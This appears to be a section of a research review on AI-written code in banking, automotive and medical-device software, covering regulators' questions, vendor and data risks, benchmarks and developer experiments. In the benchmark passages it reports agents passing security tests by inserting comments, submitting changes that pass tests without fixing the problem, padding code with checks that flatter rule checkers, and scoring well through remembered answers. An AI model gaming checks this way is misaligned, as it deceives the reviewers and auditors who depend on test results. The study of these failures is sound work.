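*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the attorneys general's warning with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The two sides are mostly addressing different problems, though they also disagree about how urgently the government should act. The attorneys general focus mainly on the companies that develop AI, and cite incidents in which those companies' agents got out of control. Even if Congress met all five of their demands, the bank would still have to decide who may review its payment limit.

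### What supervisors asked banks in 2026

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were also privately questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because they were concerned that AI could disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected.

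None of these supervisors is reported in the article as mentioning AI-written code. The question about autonomous systems is the most relevant, since a bank would struggle to answer it without knowing which of its agents can release code. A good recovery plan would also help with a defective change, whoever wrote it. The article relies on unnamed sources and covers only some of the questions, so supervisors may also have asked about generated code.

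### The vendor's model and the bank's data

Anand and colleagues also report growing attention to banks' dependence on outside technology providers. DORA leaves a financial firm fully responsible for the services it buys. If a vendor updates its model and the new version is more likely to omit a currency conversion, the bank is responsible for any resulting errors.

An update to the agent that writes code is easier to handle, because the bank still tests every change the agent makes. An update to the reviewing agent alters the control itself, while the approval records look the same as before. COSO recommends reassessing the risk before such an update affects operations, and suggests that vendors may need to be required to give notice. The bank could then test whether the new version still finds the known defects in a set of old code changes.

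When a supplier's services are part of a company's information system, the company's auditor can use a report by the supplier's own auditor. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider what period the report covers and what has changed since. If the vendor replaced its model in November, a report covering January to September is poor evidence about the new one. It is doubtful whether these rules apply to an agent that only drafts code, but they are more likely to apply if a bank counts the agent's reviews as a control.

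A vendor can also withdraw a model, or a bank may have to stop using it, as Goldman Sachs's bankers in Hong Kong did. DORA requires firms to consider whether they have enough in-house competence to manage and secure an outside service. A bank could meet that requirement without being able to maintain the code on its own, and so be unable to correct its payment limit quickly if the agent became unavailable.

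A hosted agent also sends information out of the bank. Its prompts can include source code, error messages and the contents of any file it opens. The code for the payment limit is sensitive even without customer data, because a fraudster could learn from it how large a payment can be before a second employee looks at it. The European Commission's standards require firms to prevent and detect leaks when they transfer information, and to have suitable confidentiality arrangements with third parties.

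Customer data can leak through routine debugging. If a payment to a shop fails and a developer pastes the error record into the agent's prompt, the shop's account details go to the agent's vendor. DORA's standards normally allow only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data in development and test systems. Unaltered production data may be stored there only for specific tests, for a limited time and with approval, and pasting a record into a prompt bypasses these controls.

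The PCI Security Standards Council advises firms to keep passwords, access tokens, cryptographic keys and unprotected card data away from AI systems. This takes some effort with a coding agent, because developers sometimes leave passwords in configuration files the agent can read. atsec goes further and bars its staff from putting customers' confidential data into public AI tools, even under a commercial licence. A bank can keep its data in-house by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The vendor can't change or withdraw that copy, but the bank has to secure the model and test any replacement itself.

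## Laboratory tests of generated code

The rules for aircraft, cars, medical devices and banks set out how a firm must check its code, but they don't indicate how many defects the checks will have to find. Laboratory tests try to measure this by scoring the code a model or coding agent writes for a fixed set of tasks, before anyone reviews or repairs it. If two models do the same tasks in the same harness, a difference in their scores comes from the models or from chance, not from the skill of the developers who use them.

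Researchers score the code in three main ways. They can run tests, which show whether the code does what the task asked, at least for the inputs tested. They can use static analysis, which also works on code that can't run by itself, such as a single function from a braking system. Or they can attack the running program with malicious input. A successful attack proves that the code has a vulnerability, but a failed one proves little, since a different attack might have worked.

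The measured rate of flaws in generated code can depend heavily on how the code is checked. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) recounts an earlier test of code from GitHub Copilot, in which the static analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human reviewers found it in 73.84%. If the reviewers were right, CodeQL missed at least three quarters of the flawed samples.

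### Car code from AUMOVIO

Most laboratory tests use open-source projects or invented exercises. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, instead used code that the car supplier AUMOVIO had written for production vehicles. The researchers, from AUMOVIO and Amazon Web Services, collected more than 6,000 C and C++ functions and held back 822 (574 in C and 248 in C++) for the test.

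For each of the 822 functions, a model received the function's name, inputs and outputs, its documentation, the full text of its requirements, and descriptions of the other functions it could call. Some functions also came with a diagram of the intended behaviour. The model then wrote the function's body. This is close to a car programmer's normal work, because car makers and their suppliers usually fix the interfaces before anyone writes the code.

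The researchers tested three versions of Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights. They used the first with a prompt alone and fine-tuned (further trained) the other two on AUMOVIO's own functions, removing near-duplicates first for one of them. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro with the prompt alone. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026.

The researchers scored the code with checkers they wrote for rules inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, a standard for the structure of car software. The coding rules require, for example, checking that a pointer (a stored memory address) is valid before using it. The architecture rules cover how the layers of the software may depend on each other. Each checker searches the function's text for a pattern. The table gives the average number of violations per function.

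| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt alone | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompt alone | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompt alone | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
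| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, the engineers did worse than every model, with twice as many coding violations as the best one. Zinovyeva and colleagues reject the conclusion that AUMOVIO should therefore let a model write its C code. When they inspected the code, they found that the models add defensive checks everywhere, which improves their results in the checkers. An engineer often leaves a check out because another part of the program has already made it.

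Suppose a function reads a wheel's speed through a pointer, and its only caller has just confirmed that the pointer is valid. The engineer's version doesn't repeat the check, so the checker, which analyzes only this function, counts a violation. The model's version repeats the check and gets a clean score, and it would get the same score even if it read the speed of the wrong wheel.

The extra checks also take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code will take to run, which matters in a system that must react within milliseconds. If the pointer can never be invalid, no normal test will reach the code that handles an invalid one, so someone has to explain the gap in structural coverage.

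The engineers' C++ code had the fewest coding violations, which supports the researchers' explanation. The C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, which a model can't satisfy by adding checks. The comparison was also uneven, because the models' prompts included the scoring rules, with examples of passing and failing code, whereas the engineers wrote their functions before the assistant existed.

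The larger gap in the study is that nobody compiled the generated functions, ran unit tests on them or checked that they met their requirements, so a function that did nothing might have scored well.

### Nine developers try the assistant

Zinovyeva and colleagues also built an assistant with three tools. *Generate* writes a function, *edit* changes existing code, and *verify* checks code against the rule sets. An agent can call all three, but a developer can also run *verify* directly on any code at any time. The researchers wanted this because a model that has just written a function is poorly suited to judge whether that function needs further review.

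This lets the developer decide when a check happens, which is part of independence. But the same rule sets guide both *generate* and *verify*, so a missing or wrong rule would lead to correlated errors in the two steps.

Nine AUMOVIO developers volunteered to use the assistant on their own production work for two weeks. Four used it daily and four rarely did. On average, they rated the experience 3.89 out of 5. When asked how often the assistant's code conformed to the rules, one developer answered "always", five "most of the time", two "sometimes" and one "never". The developers seem to have trusted the code less than one would expect from the violation counts, and their caution was probably justified.

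The researchers present *verify* as the most-used tool, but it received four votes and the other two received three each. They advise treating only large gaps as informative because there were so few participants. More interestingly, developers also ran *verify* on code written by people, which suggests the tool could be useful even in a firm that doesn't let agents write code.

Six of the eight respondents preferred the prompt-only models to the fine-tuned ones, perhaps because they were faster. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Pro answered in roughly 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned models took about 85 to 94. The model with the fewest violations in C, Qwen3-32B with the prompt alone, was the slowest at 110 seconds.

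All of this comes from a survey. The researchers did not log how often anyone used the tools, or record whether the developers committed any generated code or how much they edited it first. The pilot shows that some engineers found the assistant useful, but not whether their software became safer.

### MISRA rules and invented car signals

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) tested five free chatbots running older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each was asked for C++ code that calculates checksums (short numbers used to detect whether data has changed in transit) and complies fully with MISRA C++. None of the programs complied. PC-lint Plus, a commercial static analyser, found between 13 and 67 violations in each, although the programs were only 52 to 69 lines long.

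These counts are also a poor guide to quality. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations, but it didn't compile. ChatGPT's had 18, but 16 of them were in two lines of test code. When Umer pointed out a violation of a mandatory rule in the checksum code itself, ChatGPT corrected it. One program from each chatbot is too few to rank the models, but the study shows that asking for compliant code was not enough to get it.

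*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on one small task, writing a Python program that turns off a car's windscreen wipers when someone opens the bonnet. The program needed two signals from a public catalogue of vehicle signals, one reporting whether the bonnet is open and one setting the wiper mode. After a failed attempt, the researchers gave the model the errors and let it try again, for up to five attempts.

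With a one-line request, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and an OpenAI model called Codex invented signals. When the prompt included a list of 20 real signals, they stopped inventing them but confused the wiper mode with another signal with a similar name. When the prompt also included a program skeleton, GPT-4.1 succeeded on its second attempt and GPT-4o on its third. Codex never succeeded, and the seven smaller models produced nothing sensible under any prompt.

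Inventing a signal is a less dangerous mistake than choosing the wrong real one, because the program fails as soon as it tries to use a signal that doesn't exist. A program that uses the wrong real signal can run without an error message and leave the wipers moving.

The researchers' scoring didn't reflect this difference very well. Every program started at 1.0 and lost 0.2 for a compilation or runtime error and 0.1 for misusing a signal. Codex's final program scored 0.9 even though it let the wipers keep running with the bonnet open, the one thing it was supposed to prevent.

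Neither study is a good guide to the agents of 2026, which can search the signal catalogue, run a static analyser and correct their own code before a person sees it. These agents should make fewer of the same mistakes. The hardest mistake to eliminate is probably choosing the wrong one of two real signals, because the tools' output may not reveal it.

### Code that works and code that is also secure

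A program can do everything its user asked and still be open to attack. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from an archive file. It may handle ordinary archives correctly but allow a specially made one to write files outside the intended folder. A user who tries it only with ordinary archives will not notice the flaw.

Researchers measure this gap by running one set of tests for function and another for security. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 features of open-source Python projects. For each task, they started from a change that had fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before it, and removed the whole feature. An agent then had to rewrite the feature from a description that covered only what the feature should do. They kept a task only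 if the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both.

Claude Sonnet 4, running in the SWE-agent harness, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. In one case it wrote a password check for Django, a widely used web framework. The check judged passwords correctly, but in some situations it responded faster for existing usernames than for nonexistent ones, so an attacker could find out who had an account by timing the responses. A bank's functional tests would be unlikely to measure this difference in response time.

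Each task in *BaxBench* (2025) instead requires the complete server side of a web application. The 392 tasks cover every combination of 28 applications and 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark's exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked.

The models in both studies are now old. Endor Labs, a company that sells code security tools, has tested newer ones on a modified version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. It excludes tasks with unreasonably strict security tests from the score and gives no credit for answers the agent looked up or remembered. The first two rows below come from the company's leaderboard, and the rest from Compagna's *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is the third column divided by the second.

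| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code (February 2026) | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code (March 2026) | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code (September 2026) | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code (September 2026) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

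Between the first two models, security improved only because more of the code worked. For the later models, the secure share of working code is about three times as high. Endor Labs refined how it detects remembered answers during the year, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. More than half of the working code from the best agents still failed the security tests.

Wu and colleagues found a wider gap between working and secure code in October 2026, using 450 tasks in seven languages, including C, C++ and Java. The six agents they tested wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for 25.1%. The researchers asked for each piece of software at three sizes (a function, a whole file and a larger part of the project), and the best agent produced secure, working code at all three sizes in 12%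 of cases. They did not test Fable 5.1, which did much better than Fable 5 in Endor Labs's tests.

The researchers deliberately chose situations where it is easy to introduce a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest cases they had, so these percentages do not measure how much of all generated code is vulnerable. They also do not show that agents write less secure code than people. Every SusVibes task is based on a feature that a human developer once wrote with a vulnerability, so the original developers would score zero. A fair comparison would need people to do the same tasks from the same descriptions.

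### Asking for security

The tests also leave out the written security requirements that regulated firms normally have. Wu and colleagues report that agents almost never got security right when it depended on a policy nobody had stated. If the task doesn't say which hospital staff may open a patient's record, an agent or a new employee can only guess.

Security reminders help only a little. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 exactly which type of weakness each task involved, the share of answers that were both secure and working rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, that share was 14.5%, but the share of working answers, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

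*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a small run of 28 BaxBench applications. Without any mention of security, 26 programs worked, and 17 of those were secure. When the model received relevant security requirements, only 21 worked, but 18 of those were secure. The secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86%, mostly because fewer programs worked, while the number that were both working and secure rose by one.

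### The effect of old code, remembered answers and the harness

Agents copy patterns from the code around them, which matters for banks and device makers with decades of old software. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure, so the difference in results can be attributed to that existing code.

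In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure answers was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this weakness is not limited to older models. The effect was much smaller when agents wrote a new web application next to existing insecure ones. The share of secure answers was then on average 3.4 points lower than when there were no neighbouring applications. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

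Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, and the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Asking a model separately to look for defects therefore seems well worthwhile, even when the same model wrote the code. However, the agents still missed about three in ten vulnerabilities, and the code samples were small and already known by the researchers to be faulty.

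Remembered answers can inflate benchmark scores. The repaired versions of SusVibes features are public, so a model may have seen them in training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's security score falls from 46.4% to 32.4% once remembered or copied answers no longer count. Fable 5.1's score falls from 41.3% to 37.4% (36.9% in Compagna's later article), which puts it ahead of Opus 5. The lower figures are a better guide for a bank with private code, although a language model made the final decision about which answers to discount.

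The harness also affects how well a model performs. On the Endor Labs leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro wrote working code for 44.1% of tasks in Claude Code but 27.9% in the code editor Cursor. A bank that has built its own harness, as MUFG has, can't assume that a published score applies to that harness.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

Benchmarks that measure only function can also pass code that a project's maintainers would not want. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, each with automated tests that decide whether an agent has solved it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 pull requests from agents as they would in normal work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

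The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic tests suggested, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

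Some of the maintainers' objections were about style or the project's conventions. More seriously, they found that some changes broke other code and that some passed the tests without solving the problem. The latter should worry a regulated firm most, because the evidence it shows an assessor is often a passing test.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The review was generous in some ways, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which a regulated firm could not do.

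Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, met maintainers' criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks in a benchmark by Cognition, the maker of Devin. No other model did better. The figure can't be compared with METR's because these tasks were chosen to be hard.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written for a particular change may reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this problem in 27 SWE-bench tasks and found it in one.

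The maintainers approved 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. They lacked their usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since, but a firm that relies on one reviewer's approval should still expect another reviewer to disagree fairly often.

### Testing an agent on a firm's own code

A firm could learn more from a small test of its own than from any of these benchmarks. It could use the SusVibes method on its private code by choosing defects it has already fixed, removing the affected features, and having its agent write them again from the firm's normal requirements, in the firm's own harness. Wu and colleagues did something similar with 35 of their cases, which security experts based on vulnerabilities in their companies' own Java code.

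The firm would have to keep the scoring tests and the old fixes away from the agent, and make sure the tests run the code. Wu and colleagues found that some existing security tests only searched the source text, so an agent could sometimes pass them by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests and checked that vulnerable code still failed when they pasted in the text of the fix as comments.

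By counting the defects in the agent's code, the firm could estimate how many its checks will face on similar work. It could then send the same code through its ordinary review, without telling the reviewers which changes are part of the test, and count how many defects they miss. If it mixed in features written by its own developers, it could also find out whether reviewers miss more defects in generated code than in code written by people.

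## Experiments with developers

Laboratory tests score code before anyone has reviewed it. In a regulated firm, people read, correct and sign for the code, so the outcome also depends on how well they can do this when an agent wrote it. Several experiments with students and professional developers have measured parts of this.

The more convincing experiments decide at random which developers get a coding agent. Suppose a bank finds that developers who choose to use agents release fewer defects than those who avoid them. The agents could be the reason, but the first group might also be better programmers or have easier work. If the bank assigned the agents at random, the groups would not differ systematically in these ways, and the bank could attribute a difference in defects to the agents, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains. The groups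 can still differ by chance, especially if they are small, so researchers report a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that would fit their data. If the interval includes zero, the experiment has neither shown an effect nor ruled one out.

### Why the approver's understanding matters

Financial and medical device rules rely on a named person who approves a change and can defend it later. In the payment-limit example, developer B would need to have understood the code to explain to an auditor why the currency conversion was gone.

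People pick up much of this understanding as they write code by hand, but have to acquire it separately when they prompt an agent. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) cites a focus group of 22 people who saw an organisational risk in accepting responsibility for parts of a system without fully understanding them.

### What agent users know about their own code

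In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. They randomly assigned half the students to use an agent based on GPT-4.1 that edited the code directly. The other half used a chatbot based on the same model that gave only general help with syntax, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The experiment had no group without AI.

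The agent users finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. All the students then answered unexpected questions about their own code. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower overall, which counts as a large effect. The gap varied with the type of question.

| Question about the student's own code | Agent | Syntax chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
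| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. An auditor would hardly mind that, but the third result is more worrying, because a developer who doesn't know what a piece of code is for can't explain why it is there. The two groups did equally well on the last question, which is the closest to the impact analysis that regulated firms carry out before a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code.

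In a second task, all the students used the chatbot and had 20 minutes to add features to their game. Those who had used the agent in the first task scored only 4 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. According to the researchers' statistical model, their better starting code raised their scores by about 18 points, and their weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the overall result because researchers cannot randomly assign comprehension.

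With an agent, students who knew little about web programming did as well on the first task as those who knew a lot, but they understood less of the result. A manager who judges developers by their finished work could therefore give the job of approving code to someone who can't review it.

Careful reviewing may help. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. Both groups were small, and the careful reviewers already knew more at the start. They still scored below the chatbot group's average.

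### Finding planted defects

Oertel and colleagues tested a skill closer to code review. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot based on Qwen3-32B, and read only the description of a third. The researchers randomly assigned tasks to methods so that they could compare each participant's results across the methods. They then planted four defects in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants had to find the defects by reading the code without running it.

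| Code | Defects found | Seconds per defect found (95% interval) | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 (27.0–39.3) | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 (34.4–50.1) | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 (72.2–105.2) | 12.7% |

The participants needed about 22% less time per defect in handwritten code than in chatbot code. The interval is about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be trivial. The study also cites two smaller experiments, with 15 and 21 participants, that found no clear difference in comprehension between working with and without AI. Experiments that small could easily fail to detect a difference of about 22%.

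The bottom row describes the position of an independent reviewer, who missed a third of the defects in a very short program. The experiment favoured authors who reviewed their own code, so it does not show that they should. The researchers planted the defects after the authors had finished, and the authors said they had found 59% of those in their handwritten code by remembering the original. Remembering the original would not help an author find a defect caused by their own misunderstanding, such as the misread limit in the pump example.

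The chatbot cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to 15, but the participants did not use the saved time for checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they verified the two programs, and ten of them said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done".

In both experiments, people who said they understood their code well also tended to do better on the tests of understanding. Asking approvers directly whether they understand a change may therefore be useful. However, participants' answers had no consequences in the experiments, while answering "no" in a firm delays the release, so approvers may be less willing to admit that they don't understand a change.

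### Learning an unfamiliar library

Developers also need general knowledge to review code, and agents may keep them from gaining it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this for Anthropic, which sells a coding agent and would have gained more from a result more favorable to AI. They recruited 52 developers, most with at least seven years of coding experience, and gave them two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

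The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. The reported effect size (0.74 standard deviations) implies an interval of roughly 1 to 7 points for the difference. Anthropic summarizes the scores as about 50% for the chatbot group and 65% for the other group. The chatbot group was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because the other group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. Debugging is also the skill that reviewers of generated code need most.

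How developers used the chatbot seems to have greatly affected their quiz scores. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and the developers weren't assigned to them, so these results only suggest that a firm should have developers question an agent about its code before they approve it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents need less input from developers than chatbots do.

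### Whether other developers can maintain the code

Medical devices and aircraft stay in use for many years, and the people who change their software often did not write it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change. In the first phase, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them with AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each of 75 other people, mostly professional developers, one of the resulting programs to extend without AI.

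Developers who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes to extend it, against 173 for the others. The interval for this 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment does not show that AI-assisted code is easier to extend. It also found no significant difference in code quality. With 75 participants, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half the participants took breaks, and the researchers often had to rely on participants' own estimates of their working time.

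This result is compatible with the students' poor understanding of their own code. Someone new to the code starts with no memory of it, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The loss of understanding therefore mainly affects the code's author, who is usually the first person a firm asks when something goes wrong.

The trial tested a single change to a small program, so it can't show what happens after years of changes. It also dates from late 2024, when the participants mostly used code completion and chat. One participant used the AI as much as possible and submitted 10,788 new lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. Most of that submission was comments, tests and a styling library, and it scored very well on the study's measure of code quality, but someone would still have to review it.

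### Reviewers and the "AI" label

An audit trail should record which code an agent wrote, but a reviewer who sees that label may judge the code differently. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches, both written by language models, for each of four real vulnerabilities. The researchers then falsely told the participants that a person had written one of the patches and AI the other, and let them choose again.

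Some participants switched to the supposedly human patch, and a few said its origin was the reason, though most ignored the label. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed code with or without such a label. Those who saw the label spent more time on the review but gave the code the same scrutiny. A firm could record the code's origin and hide it from reviewers, but reviewers who know where agents tend to go wrong could then not use that knowledge.

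In an early experiment, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

### Speed and misjudged benefits

Developers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards still believed it had. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them.

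That slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

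Some of the developers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of tests and documentation, differed depending on whether they could use AI. A comparison of speed alone can miss this. For a device maker, tests and documents are part of the job, and writing code faster may only lengthen the queue for review, so the useful measure would be the time until someone has properly approved the change.

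The largest trials also had no direct measure of code quality. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with a code completion tool finished 26% more tasks, with an interval of roughly 6% to 46%. According to Borg and colleagues, the share of successful builds fell at Accenture, but there was no difference across the three companies together.

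### Trials at financial firms

At least two studies took place at financial firms. In a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, staff with GitHub Copilot completed tasks 42% faster than those without it, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). Borg and colleagues add that the experiment had about 100 participants and found fewer bugs with Copilot, but that its methods were not fully disclosed. The tasks were Python programming exercises and did not involve changing the bank's systems.

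*Generative AI and labour productivity* studied programmers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group after it introduced its own coding model in 2023. Those with access produced 55% more lines of code, according to Finextra, and the gain was statistically significant mainly for junior staff. Gambacorta, of the Bank for International Settlements, calls the study a quasi-experiment, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. Lines of code are also a doubtful measure of success for a regulated firm, which has to verify every extra line.

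No published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers who were changing regulated software under the full process that regulations require. Zinovyeva and colleagues describe a pilot at AUMOVIO that involved production car code but had no control group. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that laboratory experiments are better at isolating causes, while field experiments show more about real work. For regulated software, only laboratory experiments exist so far, and their participants have to come from outside that field.

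It is hard to say which way the results would change in a regulated firm. Written requirements and design reviews might force developers to understand what an agent has done. But the experiments lasted minutes or hours and used small programs, and some of Oertel's participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task. Most of the models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that gives developers less reason to read the code closely.

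A control group is also becoming harder to find. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A regulated firm has an advantage over most researchers because it can control which tools its developers use. If it plans to introduce an agent team by team, it could randomize the order and compare the defects that later checks find in the work of teams with and without the agent.

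## Records of code changes in real projects

Open-source projects publish their whole change history, so researchers can follow agent-written code for months after a project accepts it and count how often it needs repair. But nobody assigned the agents at random, and the history often doesn't show which changes an agent made.

### How researchers find agent-written changes

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories, each holding a project's code and its history, for four kinds of trace left by coding agents. Some agents commit code under their own account. Others add a line to the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit". The agent Aider adds a suffix to the user's author name. The weakest trace is a configuration file, which shows that someone set up an agent but not which changes it made.

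Each method of finding commits made with coding agents misses many of them. In data up to October 2025, a search for commits from Claude Code's own account found 28,154. Including commits with a Claude Code label in their descriptions raised the count to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Nobody knows how many more have no label.

*AIDev* (2026) describes a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents on GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 814,000 of them, but Khosravani and Mockus found it in only 843 commits. The collection has only 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code. One reason pull request counts differ from commit counts is that many projects "squash" a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the agent's label.

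Pull requests can also be attributed to agents when people wrote some or all of the code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent had made all the substantive code changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had both made some in 22%, and a person had made them all in 6%.

A regulated firm has trouble telling an auditor which released code an agent wrote. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that pull requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the name of the developer who started the agent. If a pump maker learned that one version of a model tends to confuse millilitres with microlitres, it would want to recheck every line that version wrote. Without reliable labels, it would have to recheck all the code from that period.

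The Linux kernel project asks contributors who use AI to add an "Assisted-by" tag, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). This relies on contributors to remember the tag and to be honest about using AI. A firm that enforces labelling centrally should also check that the label is still there after the merge.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor with 1,380 that had not. They chose comparison projects with the same programming language and a similar history of activity. They dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the repository, and most adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025.

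The researchers used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the adopters. If warnings rise by 50 in an adopting project and by 20 in similar projects over the same months, the estimated effect of Cursor is 30 additional warnings. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. They found no sign of diverging trends before adoption, which makes the assumption more plausible but can't prove it.

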